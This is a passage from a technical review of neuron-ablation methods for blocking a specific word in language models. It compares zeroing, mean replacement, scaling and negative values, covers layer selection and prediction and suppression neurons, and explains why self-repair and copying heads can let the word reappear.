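The formula makes the number of neurons much less important. When the team ranked the neurons in the model MPT-7B and zeroed more than about 2,000 of them, both perplexity and toxicity rose. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity by more than 1,000. AurA adjusts the same neurons, but most are weak detectors that it changes very little, and perplexity rose by only 0.34. Reducing every chosen neuron by the same factor did not have this advantage. Halving the responses of a well-chosen set cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for AurA, but the team had to search for both the number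 of neurons and the strength of the reduction. Applying even the best uniform factor to all neurons above 0.5 did as much damage as zeroing them.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and toxicity scores for continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set. For zeroing, the team reported the neuron count that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

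| Model | Toxicity: original | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: original | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

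AurA clearly beat zeroing in the first three models, but zeroing removed more toxicity in Llama 2 and Mistral, with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing also lowered Llama 2's average accuracy on common-sense questions by about four points, while AurA left it almost unchanged. Neither method lowered Mistral's accuracy much. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral, like Llama 2, has gated feed-forward blocks, so AurA's advantage over zeroing may not hold in newer gated models.

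AurA's results are modest for blocking a word. It roughly halved toxicity in the best cases, and halving how often a model writes "coffee" would still leave the word in many texts. The AUROC measures how well a neuron detects a concept, so a researcher could keep the proportional scaling but base it instead on how much each neuron promotes the word.

*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking advantage for partial suppression. The researchers looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to six emotions and four rhetorical devices, then tested how well the model could recognise each one with those neurons suppressed. Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy in eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.7 points for humour, when it should have lowered it. Replacing their activations with a mean raised accuracy in seven. Partial suppression,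 which scaled neurons down in proportion to their activation, lowered accuracy in all ten, by 4 to 14 points.

However, this comparison isn't a fair test of scaling. The scaling method used a different set of neurons, and whenever accuracy didn't fall on a development set, the procedure increased the strength and adjusted the selection. The "mean" was also the average of the other neurons in the layer, not the neuron's own average. Still, as in Enkhbayar's test, zeroing neurons associated with something often strengthened it.

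Several later methods build on AurA or address the same problem. *SGM* (2025) applies AurA's formula to models that process images as well as text, but only to neurons whose AUROC exceeds a chosen threshold. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) changes only part of a neuron's range of activations. Other methods use steering, which shifts many activations together instead of suppressing single neurons. *LinEAS* (2025) learns these shifts from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. It reduced the toxicity of Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the strength of steering as the model runs, which Suau and colleagues had suggested but not tried. It improved the trade-off between toxicity and general performance for several existing steering methods.

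### When zero is too weak

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its contribution, but other parts of the model may still promote the word. A negative activation reverses the contribution, so a neuron that promoted "coffee" now suppresses it. In the illustration, moving from zero to −1 lowers the probability of "coffee" from 0.12 to 0.06.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, had to set neurons to negative values to stop models from answering in a particular language. They identified neurons that were active mainly in one or two of 21 languages. They gave the models 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons for English, French and other major languages one after another. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the neurons to zero did not work, so they used −1. In Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, no value from 0 to −2 worked, so they used −2.5.

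With the English neurons at these values, Llama sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. Some English answers remained even after the team had suppressed several languages, possibly because the method found very few neurons for English. Its broadest selection in Llama had 151 English neurons and 2,286 Chinese ones. The team chose the negative values because they worked, and acknowledged that the quality of text in the forced languages needs more study.

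Setting activations to zero was more useful when combined with another change. In a separate test, the team asked Llama six simple questions in each language and tried to make it answer in a different one. Adding the target language's average activations to that language's neurons succeeded in 43 percent of cases. Also zeroing the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55 percent. When the team still zeroed those neurons but replaced the target neurons' activations with the averages instead of adding them, the success rate was only 43 percent. Adding may have done better because it keeps the variation in a neuron's activation from one context to the next.

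Setting activations to negative values to block a word carries extra risks. In GPT-2, an activation of −1 is far outside the range a neuron can produce, so later layers were not trained on such values. In gated models, negative activations are normal but can promote a word, so the researcher has to check the sign of each neuron's static score and push the activation in the opposite direction.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found an even larger gap between removing and shifting activations. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, they studied multilingual BERT, which represents each word of a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron, ranked the neurons by their relevance to properties such as tense or gender, and changed the highest-ranked ones. In most settings, setting about 400 neurons to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers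 7 and 12, did not change the model's output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

They then shifted the entries towards the values typical of the opposite property:

new value = old value + α × (average for the other property − average for the current one)

The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked entry and smaller for the rest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 entries changed the predicted word in 49 percent of cases, and in 37 percent the result was the same word with a different gender. Zeroing the same 50 entries caused errors in only 1 percent of cases, and none of these errors changed the gender.

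The comparison makes setting neurons to zero look less effective than it is. A shift of up to eight times the average difference is a much stronger intervention than setting a value to zero. BERT could also see the word it was predicting, which gave it plenty of other evidence that a model writing new text lacks. The result still shows that shifting values in a chosen direction can work where setting them to zero fails.

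*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) also reports better results from strengthening units that help with a task than from weakening those that don't. In Llama 2 7B Chat, weakening unhelpful units raised accuracy on a cause-and-effect test from 70.8 to 71.6 percent, while strengthening helpful ones raised it to 82.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on two other tests. The equivalent for blocking "coffee" would be to strengthen neurons for acceptable alternatives as well as switching off those for "coffee".

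### Choosing a replacement

Setting the neurons to zero is a reasonable first choice for blocking a word because it is simple and usually removes more of a neuron's contribution than setting it to its average value. If this makes unrelated text worse, the researcher can try the average value or partial suppression. If the model still produces the word, the researcher can try a small negative value or a shift towards another word, using separate prompts to choose the strength.

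| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple; needs no example texts; equals deleting the neuron | Disturbs other text if the neuron is usually active; may be too weak |
| Mean | Keeps the neuron's usual contribution; isolates what it adds in this context | Removes less of the push towards the word; depends on the texts used |
| Random other input | Uses only values that the neuron really takes | Did the most damage in most of the tests by Pochinkov and colleagues |
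| Matched input | Strongest effect in the tests by Han and colleagues | Needs a suitable matched text for each context |
| Peak value | Least damage in two text-generating models | Untested on feed-forward neurons; little better than the mean |
| Optimal constant | Least damage of any fixed value | Needs training; may preserve the word if fitted on texts that contain it |
| Scaling down | Tolerates a long list of neurons if the strength varies by neuron | Leaves part of the push; zero removed more toxicity in two gated models |
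| Negative value | Pushes against the word; worked for languages where zero failed | Can leave the normal range; needs the correct sign for each neuron |
| Shift towards another word | Changed outputs in BERT where zero did almost nothing | Needs examples of the alternative; strength needs tuning |

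## Which layers to target

A search for neurons that promote "coffee" will usually return candidates from many layers. To find which layers work best for switching neurons off in a particular model, researchers can run a layer sweep, repeating the same ablation in each layer in turn and comparing the results.

### A fair layer sweep

1. Score every neuron for the target word with the same method and the same prompts, and rank the neurons within each layer.
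2. Switch off the top n neurons in one layer. Use the same n, the same kind of replacement value and the same token positions in every layer.
3. Let the model write from a second set of prompts and measure the blocking rate.
4. Measure the damage, for example as the rise in perplexity on text unrelated to the word.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times with n random neurons from the same layer.
6. Do the same in every layer, then plot one point per layer, with damage on one axis and blocking on the other.

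The method used to rank neurons can bias the comparison between layers. Vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers, so a sweep that used it would switch off poorly chosen neurons there and make those layers look ineffective. Gradient scores give a fairer comparison because they include indirect effects.

As an illustration, suppose a researcher switches off 100 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Large, whose 36 layers have numbers from 0 to 35.

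| Layer | Blocking rate, chosen neurons | Blocking rate, random neurons | Rise in perplexity, chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 19% | 4.0 |
| 18 | 15% | 3% | 0.2 |
| 31 | 55% | 4% | 0.3 |
| 35 | 60% | 12% | 1.5 |

Layer 31 is the best choice here. Layer 35 blocks the word slightly more often but does five times the damage. In layer 0, random neurons block the word almost as often as the chosen ones, so most of the apparent blocking comes from general disruption.

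Each layer needs its own control, in which random neurons are ablated, because some layers are more fragile and which ones are fragile can depend on the prompt. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, later layers could compensate for damage to early ones in the ordinary grammar test. When the researchers primed the model with other text, the neurons for grammar were concentrated in the last layers, and ablating random neurons there also did more harm.

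However, random neurons are an easy control to beat. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's scores on four benchmarks fell to zero only after it lost nearly 10 percent of all its neurons at random. The damage measurement is therefore needed to tell neurons for "coffee" from neurons the model needs for everything.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) combines both requirements in one rule, although it ablates SAE features instead of neurons. For each layer and sentence, the researchers ran the model with nothing ablated, with the chosen features ablated, and with the same number of random features ablated. In the same layer, ablating the chosen features had to affect ungrammatical sentences more than ablating random ones did, and leave well-formed sentences almost unchanged. A sweep for "coffee" could use the same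 rule, replacing the ungrammatical sentences with ones that lead to the word and the well-formed sentences with ones that don't.

A layer sweep also needs to vary the number of neurons switched off. *RACE* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-4B that suppressed the same fraction of programming-related neurons in every layer. Accuracy on one programming test was 83.5 percent with no neurons suppressed, 82.9 percent with 0.1 percent suppressed, 40.2 percent with 0.5 percent, and 1.2 percent with 1 percent. A sweep that used only a very small or very large number of neurons could give nearly the same result in every layer, making it impossible to tell which layer is best.

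Switching off 100 neurons in a final layer may remove more than switching off 100 in a middle layer, because the output of the feed-forward blocks tends to be largest in the final layers. By testing several numbers of neurons in each layer, the researcher can compare how much blocking each layer achieves for the same rise in perplexity.

Testing one layer at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other across layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model follow "an" with a vowel sound. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several could substantially disrupt the prediction, so testing each layer separately would probably have missed them all. To find such groups, a researcher can ablate neurons in several adjacent layers at once, or switch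 off the top neurons in every layer and then restore one layer at a time.

A full sweep of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers, with 200 prompts and 20 sets of neurons per layer (one chosen and 19 random), would require generating 36 × 20 × 200 = 144,000 texts. It takes less computation to compare the probability of "coffee" at fixed points in a text first, and then generate full outputs only for the most promising layers.

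### The nearest published sweep

No published study seems to measure, layer by layer, how well switching off a set of neurons blocks a single word. The company DEJAN described the closest test on its blog. It looked for the layers that let Gemma 4, a 35-layer model, give its own name. For each layer, the company removed the attention block, the feed-forward block or the whole layer, and checked whether the model still gave its name.

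Removing the feed-forward block in layer 5, 6, 8, 13, 15 or 23 made the name disappear. Without the block in layer 5, the model answered that it had no personal name and was a large language model. Removing only the attention block in those layers left the name intact.

All six layers are in the first two-thirds of the model, which supports targeting early and middle layers. But removing a whole block is much more drastic than switching off chosen neurons, and the results concern one fact about the model. DEJAN also switched off each of the 6,144 neurons in layer 5, one at a time, and lists this among its failed methods. The name may depend on many neurons in that layer, or on a few that can replace each other.

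The remaining evidence is indirect. Some studies locate word-promoting neurons without switching them off, while others intervene on neurons or layers in tasks other than blocking words.

### Where the word-promoting neurons are

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* sorts neurons by the shape of their vocabulary projections. A prediction neuron strongly raises a small group of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers such a group. Both have high kurtosis, so the researchers told them apart by skew. With z for a token's score,

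skew = average over all tokens of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)³

Cubing keeps the sign, so the skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly positive and negative if they are mostly negative.

The researchers computed both measures for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random starting point, and found almost the same pattern in all five. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about halfway through the layers, then suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end of the network. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score them, which might have produced the pattern artificially. But the results were similar in five Pythia models, which use separate vectors.

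Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to Microsoft's Phi models and connected it to what the layers do. They converted the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities and compared these with the model's final prediction. In the first half of the model, the two barely got closer. The gap began to close as prediction neurons appeared, and these were most common about 85 percent of the way through. From such measurements, the team proposed four overlapping stages:

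| Stage | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | The model joins tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle layers | It works out what the text is about |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Many neurons together promote likely next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Suppression neurons adjust the final probabilities |

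The " an" neuron that Miller and Neo found fits this account well. It is in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, about 85 percent of the way through the model's 36 layers. The three neurons for saying "Austin" were also in late layers, the last two of Llama 3.1 8B.

The method somewhat favours this result because it relies on vocabulary projections. The counts show where neurons directly promote words, which helps find neurons to switch off, but they don't rule out important neurons in other layers.

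### Suppression neurons in the last layers

The last layers contain both neurons that promote a word and neurons that suppress it, so switching off neurons there can make the word more likely. The risk is greatest when a researcher chooses neurons by their activations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is actually one they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to fire just before a year. The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the model from becoming overconfident.

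The "weather" neuron described earlier fired after the word, so measuring activations just before the word would have avoided that mistake. Measuring there would not help with a suppression neuron for "coffee", which would also be active just before the word.

Lad and colleagues found a similar problem with the ending "-ing". They trained simple classifiers on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best classifiers based on a single neuron used suppression neurons. Choosing the neuron whose activation best predicts a word could therefore mean choosing one that makes the word less likely.

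Classifiers that combined several prediction neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron classifier, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. The team takes this as evidence that the neurons jointly determine the prediction, in which case removing one would rarely change the result. The team did not ablate these neurons, but the finding suggests choosing a group of them and checking the sign of each one's effect.

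Gerstner and Schütze found that prediction and suppression neurons also tend to be in the last layers of OLMo-7B. Checking the sign is especially important in this model because its neurons are gated.

### What happens when late neurons are off

One advantage of targeting late neurons is that fewer later components can offset their loss. In GPT-2 Large, a neuron in layer 31 has four layers after it, while one in layer 8 has 27.

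The clearest demonstration comes from *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, in which Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Each of the model's 729 main tokens stands for putting one digit in one cell, so choosing a move is like choosing a word. In the last feed-forward block, they found 91 neurons that each fire when only one digit can go in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and ten had two.

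The test used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Each neuron for the cell that the model was about to fill was set to its average activation. The logit of the correct digit fell by 11.4, almost five times the effect of the coffee neuron in the earlier illustration, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit of the other valid move rose by only 0.66.

This shows that switching off one or two late neurons can stop a model from choosing a token while barely affecting another valid choice. But each of these neurons raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount. Before the last feed-forward block, the model already ranked the correct digit first among the nine in 98.8 percent of cases. Earlier layers had therefore selected the digit, and the neuron caused the model to fill that cell. A similar neuron in a language model might promote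 all words for hot drinks after earlier layers had selected "coffee".

The test was also easier than blocking an English word. The model had a small vocabulary and clear rules, and it usually split its probability about evenly between the two valid moves, so blocking one left a good alternative. When "coffee" is by far the most likely next word in an English sentence, no other word is an equally good replacement.

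Late neurons play a similar role in arithmetic, but many more of them are involved. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that 84 percent of the neurons with the largest direct effects on the answer came after layer 18, and that feed-forward blocks 19 to 27 were mainly responsible for writing the answer. About 700 neurons accounted for 80 percent of the combined direct effect of the top 4,587, so switching off only a few dozen may not be enough, even in the right layers.

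In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models follow instructions by comparing ordinary Llama models with versions trained to follow them. They copied the weights of individual neurons and attention heads from the trained version into the original, and measured how much of the trained version's internal response to an instruction this reproduced. They also copied activations from one model to the other, and tested the most important components by ablation.

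The main example was an instruction to answer entirely in capital letters. The results suggested that neurons in early layers carry information about the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers pass it on, and neurons in later layers turn it into output. Ablating the later neurons rapidly destroyed the model's ability to follow the instruction, while restoring them in the original model recovered much of that ability.

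Ablating more neurons also had different effects in early and late layers. The effects of ablating late neurons roughly added up, and those neurons' vocabulary projections were easier to interpret. Removing a fairly small group of early neurons could make performance collapse suddenly, even though no single neuron accounted for the collapse. If neurons for a word behave the same way, a researcher can gradually adjust how many late neurons to ablate, whereas ablating early neurons may have little effect until removing one more breaks the model.

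These neurons controlled writing style, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a model chooses a particular word. Another of its tasks, answering without commas, sounds closer to blocking a token, but the neurons involved help the model obey the ban, so switching them off should bring the commas back.

### The case for earlier layers

Switching off neurons in late layers can stop a model from writing "coffee", but earlier layers may already have determined that the sentence is about a hot morning drink, so the model would probably write "tea" or "espresso" instead.

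In the Sudoku model, middle layers can strongly influence the choice of digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the residual stream to indicate that the correct digit was already in the same row, column and box. At layer 4, this lowered the digit's logit by about 25, more than twice the effect of switching off the late neurons, and changed the top prediction in almost every case. The new prediction was a valid move on the original board 73 percent of the time. However, the change gave the model false information instead of removing a neuron's contribution, so the larger effect doesn't show that switching off neurons in layer 4 would work better.

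Evidence from toxic language is harder to interpret. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,300 harmless-looking prompts that led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. They added noise to the vectors representing the most provocative phrase in each prompt, then restored the original output of one layer at a time and measured how much of the toxic word's probability returned. For most prompts, restoring the feed-forward blocks in the first six of the model's 48 layers had the largest effect.

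The team then edited the weights so that the model would respond to the prompts with a fixed refusal. These are the results of editing several layers at once:

| Layers edited | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.19 |
| Random layers | 28.61% | 106.06 |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 37.37% | 133 |
| Layers chosen by the noise test | 53.42% | 105.63 |

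The paper's best-known result, a fall in toxic outputs from 62.86 to 28.61 percent, came from editing random layers, so it is not evidence that early layers are the best target. Editing the layers the noise test identified raised perplexity almost as much but removed far less toxicity.

Some of the improvement from editing random layers may also have come from broken text. In one example, the edited model repeated "provocative prompts", a phrase from the fixed refusal, over and over. Such output is non-toxic but not useful. On a sample of 100 prompts, a language model judge gave outputs an average quality score of 2.73 after edits to random layers, compared with 3.29 after edits to the layers from the noise test.

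Deleting the toxic response is closer to blocking a word than writing in a refusal is. On about 100 prompts, Das and colleagues changed the weights to make the first toxic token less likely, without supplying a replacement. Doing this in the layers identified by the noise test left 22 percent of outputs toxic, with a perplexity of 102. Writing a refusal into the same layers left 31 percent toxic, with a perplexity of 106. Deleting in random layers from the first 15 lowered toxicity to 19 percent but raised perplexity to 126. Choosing layers with the noise test therefore seems to have limited the damage to the model, although the sample was small and the team did not switch off individual neurons.

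The noise test may also reflect how the model processes the prompt more than how it produces the toxic word. The noise affects the phrase from the first layer onwards, so restoring an early layer repairs the information before later layers use it. A researcher who wanted to use these early neurons for blocking would have to switch them off throughout the prompt.

An idea may not depend on a small set of neurons in any layer. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied DPO, a training method that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. In four models, the neurons most closely linked to toxicity accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the reduction came from changes spread across all the feed-forward neurons. Shaik and colleagues found that combined measurements from a whole layer indicated toxic text more reliably than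 single neurons did. Broad ideas like toxicity may be spread across more neurons than narrow ones like coffee, so these results are weaker evidence about narrow ideas.

### What to try first

To block an exact word, the best place to start is the last third of the model, which is layers 24 to 35 in GPT-2 Large. A researcher can switch off, as a group, the neurons there that measurably promote the word on the prompts, and leave on those that suppress it. The final layer is worth testing separately because it may contain many suppression neurons, as well as the entropy neurons that change the model's confidence. If the word still appears, the next step is to add neurons from the middle layers.

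For blocking an idea rather than a particular word, middle layers are a better first guess, but the evidence is weaker. The intervention probably has to cover the prompt as well as the new text, and it may need many more neurons. Lad and colleagues found that deleting a whole layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, usually preserved 72 to 95 percent of a model's prediction accuracy. Switching off a few dozen neurons in one middle layer is therefore unlikely to remove an idea, so it is better to ablate neurons in several adjacent layers together. The first layer is a poor target because deleting it made the models' predictions almost useless.

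Prediction neurons are mostly in the late layers of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi and OLMo, but exact layer numbers carry over less well between models. In the Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer could be prediction neurons and 25 percent suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of the Pythia models but left those of GPT-2 largely intact. Lad and colleagues could not tell whether this difference was due to training, the order of the blocks or the number of layers. They also averaged their results over many tokens, so a particular word may not follow the general pattern.

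Choosing layers takes more care in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that most of them have prediction and suppression neurons in final layers that run only once, but one model, Ouro, also has some in the repeated block. Switching off a neuron there would remove it from every pass, including earlier passes, where it might do something other than promote the word.

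When moving to a new model, a researcher should therefore convert the layer number to a relative depth. In a model with 32 layers, 85 percent of the way through is around layer 27, so the researcher can start the sweep there and work outwards.

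## Why the word can still appear

A model may still write "coffee" after a researcher has switched off the neurons that promote the word. This has four likely causes, each of which leaves a different sign in the model's scores or text.

| Cause | Sign | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Other neurons or attention heads also promote the word | Its logit falls as far as predicted, but the word is still the most likely choice | Find the remaining promoters and ablate them too |
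| Later components offset the loss | Its logit falls less than predicted | Search again with the first neurons off |
| The model spells the word from other tokens | The target tokens become unlikely, but the word is still in the text | Add the new tokens to the target list |
| The model copies the word from the prompt | Failures are concentrated in prompts that contain the word | Look for the attention heads that copy it |

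The predicted fall in the word's logit is the sum of the direct effects of the neurons that are off, which is 2.4 in the coffee illustration. If the logit falls by 2.4 but the probability only drops from 0.99 to 0.90, the ablation worked as intended and other components are also promoting the word. If the logit falls by only 0.7, later layers have compensated for most of the predicted fall. To find out which layers, the researcher can hold later components at their outputs from before the ablation, a few at a time, and see when the logit falls further.

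A different spelling is easy to detect from the tokens the model produced. If the model now writes " cof" followed by "fee", the neurons that promote " cof" have to be found in a separate search. Copying and self-repair are harder to deal with.

### Copying from the prompt

If someone asks a model whether coffee is bad for the heart, attention heads can copy "coffee" from the question into the answer. The best-studied heads of this kind copy names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output.

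This mechanism operates in more than one kind of sentence. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that part of it in GPT-2 Medium is a general routine for copying from a list of options in the prompt. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified the same model's attention heads from their weights and found 31 name-copying heads besides those already known. Switching off feed-forward neurons leaves all of these heads in place. The evidence concerns names, but heads that copy ordinary nouns would cause the same problem.

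A simple test is to replace "coffee" with "tea" in the prompt and leave everything else unchanged. If "coffee" disappears from the answer, the model was probably copying it from the prompt.

Switching off the heads that copy a word may not be enough to block it, because other heads lower the scores of copied words. When the copying stops, these heads suppress the word less, so it can still appear. Removing the three heads that copy names (the name movers) triggers self-repair, in which the rest of the model partly makes up for the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of this self-repair to two suppressing heads.

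### How researchers found self-repair

Researchers first observed self-repair in the study of GPT-2 Small. When they removed the three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the gap between the two logits, shrank by only 5 percent, far less than expected. Several other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, contributed more to the right answer. The heads that normally push names down did so less, and one of them began to contribute to the right answer.

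Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found that the gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held those heads at their original outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the heads' behaviour was preserving the answer.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole layers. When they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score (logit) of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The 2022 study had suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, as a possible cause. McGrath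 and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Switching off a neuron can also stop later neurons from counteracting it, which can look like a backup taking over. Suppose the coffee neuron adds 2.4 to the word's logit, and later neurons respond to its output by subtracting 70 percent of that, or 1.68. Switching off the coffee neuron also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.72. The probability of "coffee" falls from 0.60 to 0.42, rather than to the 0.12 that would result from losing the full 2.4, although no component has started promoting the word.

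Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. It was usually incomplete, though sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and removing the head made the correct word more likely. The average amount of self-repair is therefore a poor predictor for any one prompt.

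Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair, in which the rest of the model partly compensates for a removed attention head. The first is the final rescaling step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. This offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe the figure as only a rough guide. The second is that a few neurons in the last feed-forward block, which normally counteract the head's effect, do so less when the head is removed. In Llama 7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of a head's contribution. But the neurons differed between prompts, and for one head in a small Pythia model, no single neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16 percent of cases. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single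 explanation and follows no simple rules.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for a switched-off neuron were already counteracting it, and that switching it off only removes what they were counteracting. Earlier experiments could not show this because they tested components only on or off.

The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a factual statement and answered "True" or "False". Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The outcome was the average logit across spellings of the correct answer minus the average across spellings of the wrong answer.

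The team used only the weights to list neurons and similar units whose vocabulary projections included words about truth or falsity. They then looked for units that reliably supported the correct answer on both true and false statements. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models stood out, and the team called these the core neurons. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the correct answer.

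The next step was to change the core gradually. The dose, λ, sets each core neuron's activation:

activation = midpoint + λ × (normal value − value on the partner statement) / 2

The midpoint is the average of the two values. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it has the same value for the true statement and the false one, and at −1 it has the value it would have on the partner. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a true statement and 1.0 on its false partner, the formula becomes 2.0 + λ, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the full swap at −1. Every replacement value corresponds to some dose, but with ordinary ablation the researcher doesn't choose the dose, and it differs from text to text.

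At each dose, the team measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct answer. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose there, and recorded how much of the preference for the correct answer was lost. A positive contribution, E, means that the unit supports the correct answer, and a negative one means that it works against it. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

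E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core gives no information about the answer, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with positive γ passes on the core's signal and is called a *relay*, while one with negative γ opposes the signal and is called a *counterweight*.

One counterweight is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B, whose write vector promotes "wrong". On false statements, its fitted line is

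E(λ) = −0.10 − 0.73λ

| Dose of the core | Contribution of neuron 7088 |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | −0.83 |
| 0 (no information) | −0.10 |
| −1 (full swap) | +0.63 |

Neuron 7088 therefore works against the correct answer in the unaltered model. This effect weakens as the core's signal weakens, and the neuron starts to support the correct answer at a dose of about −0.14. The measured values at the two ends were −0.72 and +0.61. A researcher who saw only the model after the swap would mistake the neuron for a backup that had switched on.

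Of 81 units that came after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for other units, because the team chose units with recognisable words in their projections.

### How well the rule holds up

If a backup switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at three doses, then used it to predict those at two doses in between. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear. A slightly curved line predicted the same points better, and the response levelled off beyond a full swap.

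The team also returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small, where they altered two name movers. Of the ten heads that came after these, seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The 2022 study had called five of them backups. The main head studied in *Copy Suppression* responded the most strongly by far.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) give separate evidence that layers oppose each other in ordinary use. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, where researchers first found self-repair, so it can't fully explain self-repair. It was also strongest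 in the first two-thirds of the layers, before most word-promoting neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out true backups, which do almost nothing until another component fails. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results are compatible because deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, but swapping an activation needn't. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is probably more relevant to blocking a word by setting neurons to zero.

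The main experiments tested a choice between "True" and "False" at a single position. No one has shown that the same rule holds for a word like "coffee" in free text, where the model has thousands of alternatives and writes many words in a row. Some neurons probably counteract the ones that promote a word, since suppression neurons are common in late layers, but no one knows how much they would weaken a block.

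### Switching neurons off as a group

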